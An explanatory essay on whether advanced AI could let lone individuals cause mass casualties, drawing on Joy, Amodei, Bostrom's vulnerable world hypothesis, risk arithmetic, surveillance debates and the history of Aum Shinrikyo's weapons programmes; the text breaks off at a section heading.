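# Could AI let individuals kill on a mass scale, and would treating the causes of violence help?

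## The claim that AI could give individuals the means of mass killing

Some AI developers, security officials and researchers fear that highly capable AI could let one person, or a handful of people, kill on a scale that once took the resources of a state. The general name for the problem is democratised misuse: deliberate harm by individuals or small groups using abilities that once belonged only to experts or governments. Mass-casualty harm means deliberate killing of anything from hundreds to millions of people, and the best-known versions of the argument concern the upper end of that range. In outline, the argument runs like this:

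1. Killing on a mass scale takes both a motive and the ability to do it.
2. Few people have ever had the ability. Nearly all of them have years of training, and people like that rarely have the motive.
3. Capable enough AI can supply the ability to anyone who can use it.
4. Some people do have the motive.
5. So, without countermeasures, one of them will eventually act.

The last step is to estimate the chance that at least one attack succeeds. Suppose that N people want to commit mass murder, that each makes an attempt in any given year with probability a, and that each attempt succeeds with probability s. Over T years, the expected number of successful attacks is N × a × s × T. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is roughly 1 − e^(−N·a·s·T). With invented values of 10,000 people, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attempt per person per year, and a one-in-a-hundred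 chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one successful attack over ten years is 63%. If any one of those three values were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 10%. Nobody knows the real values, and independence is doubtful because killers copy each other.

AI could raise the attempt rate, a, by making an attempt look feasible, or the success rate, s, by improving the plan. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) draws the same distinction. According to the paper, several attackers and plotters used AI in their planning in 2025, but there is little evidence that they did much better than they would have with older methods. The paper forecasts, however, that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could let people attempt operations that used to be beyond them.

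### From Bill Joy to Dario Amodei

The idea that technology could give individuals the means of mass killing predates chatbots. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised it in his Wired essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that the nuclear weapons of the twentieth century had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. In the twenty-first century, he expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and warned of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

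Joy also worried about self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but an organism or tiny machine that copies itself can keep doing damage long after its maker has stopped. His example of an extreme individual was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with bombs over 17 years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

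There is a gap in this. Knowledge in a library is not yet ability in a person, and Joy says little about how the angry individual would come to master molecular biology. Intelligent machines do appear in the essay, but as robots that might displace humanity, not as tutors. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the worry a general form, in a thought experiment about nuclear weapons that anyone could make.)

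Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, quotes Joy in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and argues that AI fills the gap. He still finds Joy's essay too pessimistic, though prescient. He starts from the idea that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and much to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers can carry out a school shooting, but usually lacks the training for anything much bigger. Exceptions such as Kaczynski become famous because they are rare.

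Amodei argues that AI will break the correlation between having the expertise to attack and having reasons not to. If everyone can get a virologist's help from AI, lack of expertise will no longer prevent attacks, and only motive will determine who carries them out. The loner would rise "to the capability level of the PhD virologist" without acquiring the virologist's reasons to refrain. Amodei adds that people who already have expertise might be able to do more harm than before.

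Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against a negative correlation between ability and the motive to kill. Amodei answers that the people who succeed at a difficult attack will be able people, however ability and motive are related in the wider population. If attacks became easier, less able attackers should appear in numbers, as they already do in crimes that take little skill. This reasoning is sound, but it also means that the record of successful attackers cannot confirm the negative correlation, so this part of the case rests on a plausible sketch of what scientists are like. The argument doesn't need the correlation, though. Even if the wish to kill were as common among virologists as among everyone else, hardly any virologists would have it, because there are so few of them, and giving their ability to the whole population would still multiply the number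 of dangerous people.

### What AI adds to a library

Researchers use the word uplift for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise use, such as textbooks and a search engine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a schematic formula in which a user's effective capability depends on the user's own capability, the AI's capability and the conditions of use. The user supplies the harmful aim, and the AI changes what the user can accomplish. The formula does not guarantee that AI will help. A novice, someone with little or no training in the field, may be unable to tell good advice from bad and could do worse than with a textbook.

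Much of the disagreement about uplift concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compare it to cooking, where owning a good recipe book does not make anyone a great chef. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, point out that the term covers several things: muscle memory, expert judgement that specialists could write down but mostly don't, and knowledge that exists only in teams whose members have learned to work together. Written advice should help a lot with expert judgement but hardly at all with muscle memory, which is one reason estimates of uplift differ so much.

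At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In January, the best figure Amodei could cite for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 50% reliability on tasks that take a person about four hours. Results in biology are less even. The UK government's AI Security Institute found stronger performance on biology questions, but the models it tested still struggled to complete one design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual task, would go well beyond this and do more than supply information. A novice often does not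 know what to type into a search engine, but a superintelligent system could draw up the whole plan, work out from the user's description why a step had failed, correct it, and keep doing so for months. Amodei compares this to technical support for someone who knows nothing about computers, but over a much longer period.

The argument does not require superintelligence. A system that knew as much as a good virologist and taught as patiently as a good teacher would be enough. Amodei sets a higher bar with what he calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, able to order materials and direct experiments through a computer, and running in millions of copies. The number of copies matters as well as the intelligence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind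 paper, notes that AI could give its users a large workforce along with weapons expertise, and so make a bad actor less dependent on other people. It gives the example of one person who can use a car as a weapon today and might use a fleet in the future. Needing fewer accomplices removes a safeguard, since accomplices can refuse, quarrel or go to the police.

In April 2025 Shah and colleagues judged, on early evidence, that existing models did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. Amodei reported that by the middle of that year, Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. Bill Gates,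 the co-founder of Microsoft, went further that September in an interview that Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune magazine in *'A billion deaths'*. He said that AI already has the power to help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, and that small groups could now do what once took a nation state.

The evidence for these statements varies in strength. The DeepMind and Anthropic assessments draw on tests, but each company tested its own products. A doubled chance of success is also still small if the original chance was tiny. Gates's claim is much stronger than the British test results support.

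### Why biology comes before cyberattacks

Most people who make the argument think of biology first. Amodei calls it "by far the area I'm most worried about". Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, told reporters in October that the greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

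This seems odd at first, because AI is better at computing than at biology and has already done more harm there. Amodei notes that there have been large-scale AI-led cyberattacks, some of them for state espionage. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical national infrastructure.

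Amodei still puts biology first because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. Joy made the first point in 2000, after about 25 years of work on computer networks. He argued that runaway copying in a network at worst disables machines or takes the network down, whereas in the physical world it does physical damage. To defend against a cyberattack, a programmer can write a repair once and send it to every computer that needs it. A contagious disease spreads by itself, but people have to detect it, develop a vaccine or treatment, and get that to millions of patients one by one. Amodei adds that when causing harm is so much easier than preventing it, even people with little power can do great damage, and the largest group of potential attackers becomes the one to worry about.

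Shah and colleagues reach a similar ranking. They think biology strongly favours the attacker and has a relatively low barrier to entry, and they consider chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse less significant. They are, however, considerably uncertain about how much AI adds to the biological risk. Dangerous biological knowledge is also hard to remove because it has beneficial uses. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, cites a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. Cybersecurity has the same problem, since whoever finds a flaw can either repair it or exploit it. The ranking therefore depends on the likely number of deaths and the speed of defence, and it would look less secure if a cyberattack on power or hospitals turned out to kill on a large scale.

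Expert surveys do not help much in separating the two. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts in several rounds in late 2025. "Weapons and cyberattacks" appeared among the experts' top three concerns more often than any other risk, at 26.8%. Those with relevant expertise put the chance of a catastrophe from it by 2030 at 21% on average if governments and companies carried on as usual, and at 12% if they took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses with no deaths, and the category includes states and autonomous weapons as well as lone killers. The chance that an individual uses AI to kill a million people must therefore be lower, but the survey has no separate estimate for it.

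### Where the argument can fail

Critics can dispute the argument on access, skill, motive and defence. Access covers both the AI's help and the physical things an attacker would need. AI companies put safeguards on their models, and suppliers of biological materials can screen customers' orders, although no US federal rule required screening when Amodei wrote his essay.

An attacker who gets past all that must still do the work, which depends partly on tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues, who write for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think that many people overrate this barrier. They argue that novices pick up basic laboratory technique in days or weeks, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years and remains an obstacle. AI might shrink that obstacle as its advice improves. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of AI laboratory advice rose between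 mid-2025 and 2026, though someone with better advice is still some way from running a successful experiment.

The people who want to kill a great many others may not want to do it in this way. Amodei calls this possibility the best objection to his case. Even a competent, determined attacker might face a society that detects outbreaks early, cleans its indoor air and produces vaccines quickly. Amodei favours all of these measures but expects limited protection from them for now, because so much of the damage would come before the response.

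One of the two families of proposals for prevention is restricting means, which tries to keep knowledge, tools or materials from would-be attackers. Joy wanted the most sweeping version, relinquishment, in which humanity would give up certain kinds of research altogether. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, on the reasoning that once someone had developed them, others could easily copy them. Amodei rejects relinquishing whole fields and prefers safeguards on models, transparency laws and, as the evidence gets stronger, narrower legislation. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), restriction may stop a lone attacker, who plans and carries out an attack without a group's help, but it mostly cannot stop a state programme, which governments have to deter instead.

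A root-cause response tries to change the conditions that lead people to want mass killing, such as ill health, poor schooling or inequality. Neither essay offers much of one. Joy ends with an appeal to compassion and fraternity, borrowed from the Dalai Lama and the French writer Jacques Attali, which is more a hope than a programme. None of the three defences Amodei lists against biological attack (company safeguards, government action and protection against disease) addresses the motive. Having fewer would-be killers would reduce the danger from every weapon, including those nobody has thought of yet, but a single attacker is enough. In the invented example above, halving the number of people with the motive would cut the ten-year chance of an attack from 63% to 39%. Halving the success rate would have the same effect, so the choice between the two families of response depends on which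 number people know how to halve.

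## The "easy nukes" thought experiment

Nuclear weapons are so hard to make that only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if they had been easy to make.

Bostrom's story starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's fictional version, it needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

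Szilard first tries secrecy, but he can't persuade many physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the idea. Meanwhile, physics advances until any inventive science student could work out the trick. So Szilard and Albert Einstein warn President Roosevelt, as they did in reality. The government, which in reality responded by building the bomb, tries in the thought experiment to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It has to close university departments without saying why, and the students and professors who are forced out try to guess the secret. Some guess correctly, and some of those are tempted to reveal it to impress their colleagues. Even if nobody in America talked, scientists abroad would make the same discovery.

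The government then tries to restrict the ingredients. Civilisation can't do without metal, and although police could confiscate window panes and batteries, broken glass would remain for years and people would hide what they had. By this time, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge and people who "want to see what would happen" are blowing up cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities may execute on the spot anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Even then, people would remember the method, or rediscover it once they had glass and electric current again.

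### The hypothesis and its conditions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. In Bostrom's more exact wording, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

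1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems that require states to cooperate, especially where their vital security interests are at stake.
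3. **Diverse motives.** People and states want a wide range of things. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He calculates that 15% is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know how bad a catastrophe would have to be to justify drastic changes in how people live.

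Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The black ball in this story creates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under semi-anarchic conditions, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. (His other types involve accidents, or incentives that lead ordinary people or governments to do the damage.) Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. Suppose five semi-skilled people working for a year could make one bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in such a world, although a rich terrorist organisation such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would be much more dangerous. Now suppose the same year's work would let those five people release a disease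 that kills billions. One success anywhere would be enough to destroy civilisation, and he expects this would probably happen within a few years.

A weapon that destroys only one city can still devastate civilisation if it is easy enough to make. In the easy-nukes thought experiment, no single person could build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities unnoticed, but hundreds of people could each destroy one city without coordinating or even knowing of one another.

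### The arithmetic of a small minority

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. He gives no data for this figure, but reasons that a large and varied population will include someone willing to do almost any act, however self-defeating.

If the rate is exactly one in a million, a world of eight billion has R = 8,000 willing people. If each independently succeeds with probability p in a given year, the chance of at least one success that year is 1 − exp(−Rp). This is the earlier formula with the attempt rate and the success rate combined into p. The table applies it to invented values.

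| Yearly chance of success per willing person (p) | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Time until one is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 87 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55% | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 99.97% | 1 month |

The number of people who want to kill is the same in the first and last rows. In the last row, each of them has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, yet an attack is almost certain.

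The third column gives the chance of devastation for a disease that kills billions, but not for bombs that each destroy one city. If each bomb killed a million people, 1,200 of the 8,000 (15%) would have to succeed before the deaths reached Bostrom's threshold, although the economy might collapse much sooner. "Easy" in the easy-nukes thought experiment therefore means a success rate of many per cent.

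Other writers have done similar calculations from the opposite direction, counting the people able to attack and giving each a small chance of wanting to. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if 180,000 people with sophisticated knowledge of genetic techniques each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of creating a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. If creating the plague cost a billion dollars, only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median would be 251 years. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a fuller model with one parameter for the deadliness of a civilisation's biotechnology and another for its psychology and social life. Using publication data from the medical database PubMed for the first, he got a median survival of decades to centuries, even with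 optimistic values for the second. Because half the remaining civilisations would be lost in each median period, only one in 10²⁴ would be left after 80 of them. Such results are very sensitive to the chance assigned to each person, which nobody has measured.

### What goes into p

An attacker has to get several things right in a row, so p is itself a product of the chances of passing each step. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) built a biorisk chain model on this idea, in which an attacker must pass all N steps between intention and release. They assumed that a few actors have a lot of power (money, skill, staff) while most have little, and that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve.

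When an attack takes many steps, a powerful actor is most likely to be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one stops the most people. AI help would then make little difference unless it was with the hardest step, where it could make a large one.

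*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies a six-step version of the chain to AI by comparing each scenario with the same scenario in which the attacker also has AI. R already counts the people who have formed the intention, which is the first step, so five steps remain. As a made-up example, suppose that every willing person makes one attempt a year. If the chance of passing each of the five steps is 6.3%, p is about one in a million. At 16% per step it is about one in 10,000, and at 25% about one in 1,000. Making every step about four times as likely to succeed therefore raises p about a thousandfold, which moves the world from the top row of the table to the bottom. Raising only one step from 6.3% to 25% would just quadruple p.

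*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* notes that the data for real estimates are missing and that assessors have to rely on expert judgement. It also warns against treating the probability of an attack and its consequences as independent. A more dangerous disease may be harder to obtain, and a severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response than a mild one.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next, which is also a strong assumption. Someone skilled and patient enough for one step is more likely to manage the others, and an AI system that gives good advice on one step probably gives good advice on several. The average p across all willing people can therefore be higher than the product of the average success rates for each step.

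The formula also assumes that each of the 8,000 people succeeds or fails independently. Real attackers would use the same AI models, buy from the same suppliers and hide from the same police. Bostrom expects the first bomb to inspire copycats, but it might also set off a crackdown that stopped them. Everyone's chances also depend on how hard the technology turns out to be. Suppose there is a 10% probability that p is one in 1,000 and a 90% probability that it is practically zero. The average is still one in 10,000, but the chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 55% to about 10%. If p is in fact one in 1,000, however, the world should expect eight successful attacks a year.

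### Is there a black ball at all?

The economist Robin Hanson read an early version of Bostrom's paper and was unconvinced that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. In a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computers, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, co-author of the chain model, who had compared weapons by a theoretical index of lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg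 had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

This is a good argument that we are not moving steadily towards easy nukes. It is weaker against the possibility of a black ball, which by definition would be a break with the past. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1944. AI might also do some of the work of Sandberg's support teams, and no data from 2018 or earlier could show that.

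In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen names the opposing view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that humanity, even if it stays semi-anarchic, is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, and Nielsen sees a continuum between them. He says he has implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and thinks many technology enthusiasts assume it without argument.

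Nielsen argues that a cheap and easy way to destroy the world could exist without anyone having stumbled on it, because chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once someone learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, the deserts might burn from end to end. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that a world could be vulnerable for ages without anyone suspecting it, but it is not evidence that Earth is vulnerable in this way.

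He doubts that any experiment could settle the matter, because the hypothesis covers all possible future technologies and the societies that would have them. The harm a technology does depends partly on a society's defences, just as a fire does less damage in a town with fire engines and brick walls. Bostrom also allows for this, since a vulnerability closes in his account when people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. The likelihood of a black ball therefore depends partly on what else people invent, and in what order.

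### Four ways out

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change the spread of human motives, so that no large population with the usual variety remains.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology as unrealistic and ruinous, but favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up on the first option too soon because he treats invention as a blind draw from an urn. Ćirković thinks researchers could map the space of possible technologies and avoid drawing the black balls, much as a good mechanic can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. This raises Szilard's dilemma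 again, because a map that identifies dangerous technologies precisely would also help anyone who wanted to build them. Nielsen remarks that early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired several people to found leading AI companies.

Bostrom expects little from changing motives, chiefly because a few remaining attackers, or even one, could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Threats of punishment don't deter people who will accept any harm to themselves. The remaining option for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing, with global governance to make sure that every state does it. If one country refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their freedom, someone could release the disease from there.

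Preventive policing in this sense means that the state can stop anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, with almost no failures. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the sound and pictures in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP, and the drop in ordinary crime might pay for it.

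When a crime is rare, even an excellent detector flags mostly harmless people. Suppose that the system flags 99% of the 8,000 willing people and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about eight million harmless ones, roughly 1,000 for each real threat. Human reviewers could clear most of the harmless people, but they would have to check everyone flagged. Bostrom supposes that after the loss of a few great cities the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Reaching that ratio without review would require a false alarm rate ten times lower.

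Bostrom points out that the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack, whereas the proposed surveillance system would take years to build. A government might therefore have to build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". A later, worse government could switch it fully on. He also warns that despots could protect themselves from revolt, people with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never give up power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly warns that AI-driven surveillance might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

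Ćirković adds that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He argues that membership in the apocalyptic residual can change, and that totalitarian rule is one of the things that push people into it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real people, but the point fits the arithmetic. If a police state halved p and doubled R, the chance of an attack would stay the same.

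Hanson worries that unlikely, extreme scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. He is particularly worried when writers look for new benefits of stronger government but not for new harms. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the risk that a remedy for an existential threat does more harm than good. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) weighed the benefits and drawbacks of worldwide real-time surveillance and concluded that it is not currently a good idea.

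A commenter in the online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* pointed out that Bostrom's position is more conditional than critics sometimes suggest. Bostrom holds that the case for surveillance is about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

Some writers have looked for surveillance that free people could accept. Bostrom suggests a system that works only when several independent parties give permission, and that reveals only what a particular decision requires. Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would protect existing liberties while detecting catastrophic threats. He is surprised by how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done, given that they hold far more information about people than the East German secret police had about most citizens. But neither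 company can imprison anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests AI monitors whose memories the operators would wipe, so that no human ever sees the private lives of the innocent. It presents surveillance as one possible answer if advanced AI spreads widely, including to terrorists, because defensive technology is unlikely to be good enough against every weapon.

In practice, Bostrom would begin with much smaller steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. These help most while a dangerous technology is new and only specialists can use it. He thinks that period might last several years, but an AI system that could teach anyone to use the technology would shorten it.

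## Aum Shinrikyo and the difficulty of making weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the rich Japanese cult that Bostrom uses as an example, is the closest thing to a real test of how far motive and money can take a group without the right skills. Its leader wanted to bring about the end of the world, and he had about a billion dollars and a circle of young scientists. The cult worked on biological weapons on and off for several years but, as far as anyone knows, never harmed anyone with them. It then killed people in the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. An AI adviser might have rescued the biological work if the cult lacked information, but the effect is much harder to guess if the problem was poor laboratory skills or bad management.

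The fullest account comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese second edition of a study first published in 2011 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, spent years interviewing cult members in a Tokyo prison, many of them sentenced to death. The prison limited each interview to half an hour at first and later to an hour, and did not allow recording. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, would not talk, so the researchers learned much of what they know about it from Tomomasa Nakagawa, the leader's personal doctor. They left out some technical details to avoid helping other terrorists.

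### From yoga school to nerve gas

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist whose real name was Chizuo Matsumoto, founded a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He taught at first that his followers could prevent a coming catastrophe, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The turning point seems to have been the parliamentary election of February 1990. The cult spent about $7 million and ran 25 candidates, all of whom lost. Asahara got 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. According to Danzig and colleagues, the defeat convinced him that ordinary people were not worth saving, and he ordered his senior followers to start work on a biological weapon.

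Aum could afford a weapons programme. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) reports that Japanese officials put the cult's assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. Followers handed over everything they owned. The cult also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, extorted money from towns that did not want it as a neighbour, and sold Asahara's bathwater. Its "ministry" of science and technology reportedly had more than 300 members. The minister was a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel, Endo had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University, and the chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree.

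The biological programme began in the spring of 1990. Cult members made a huge quantity of liquid in homemade equipment and released it from trucks at several targets, including Japan's parliament and Narita airport. Nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a production tank of the supposedly deadly poison and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. The cult dismantled its facilities that autumn, started again in 1992 with a different agent, and released that in Tokyo in 1993, again without any known human casualties. Neighbours complained about the smell. Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

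The cult had more success with the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 its members released some in a residential district of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, during the morning rush hour, five members released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines that meet near the main government offices. The attack killed thirteen people and sickened more than 6,000, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. The Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* counts more than 5,800 injured, including only those who received benefit payments under a law for the cult's victims. In all, the cult killed 27 people in more than a dozen attacks.

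The subway attack fell well short of mass-casualty harm, which starts in the hundreds of deaths. That may have been partly luck. The Senate investigators learned that sympathisers in the Japanese armed forces had warned the cult of a police raid planned for 20 March, and that the cult attacked in response. Danzig and colleagues believe that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. In their second edition they concluded that the cult had made a considerable amount of sarin in the laboratory but had never produced any in its factory. Nakagawa told them that the cult would have managed mass production within a few more years.

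### Four kinds of failure

The cult's leaders did most of the important work themselves. This made the programmes easier to hide, but it meant the leaders could not draw on the skills of thousands of followers, many of whom had scientific training. They also tried to make things that they could have got more efficiently from outside. Danzig and colleagues suspect they did this partly to avoid attention and partly because Asahara thought it would be quicker and cheaper.

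Bad management made the work harder. A strict hierarchy let Asahara start and pay for a weapons programme without having to persuade anyone, but it also gave power to people who were badly placed to judge the work. He promoted followers for their devotion to spiritual training. Senior members won over, isolated or killed anyone who objected to violence. The cult was also distracted by other schemes. Bleek describes its interest in plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and earthquake machines, and its purchase of land in Australia to look for uranium.

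The scientists showed poor judgement even in pursuing their own aims. According to Bleek, they twice moved on to mass production without evidence that they had anything dangerous to produce. Nakagawa tested one product on two or three thousand mice. The test showed no toxic effect, but some of the mice died, and he thought this left room for doubt. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism must be a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Rosenau (2001) suggested in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that cults may be the groups least suited to such work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere harms scientific judgement.

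Aum also lacked practical skill. Endo was a trained scientist, but he had specialised in viruses and, in Bleek's account, lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria. The staff also included a doctor, but no one who had done this particular work before.

Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several things went wrong and any one of them might have been enough to cause it. If Aum was going to fail at four or five steps of Sandberg and Nelson's chain, help from AI with any one would have taken it only as far as the next of those steps.

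The police did surprisingly little to stop the cult, but what they did disrupted its weapons work. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for fraud over a land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their facilities, and the biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. Officers later had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas, according to a newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011).

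### Are recipes enough?

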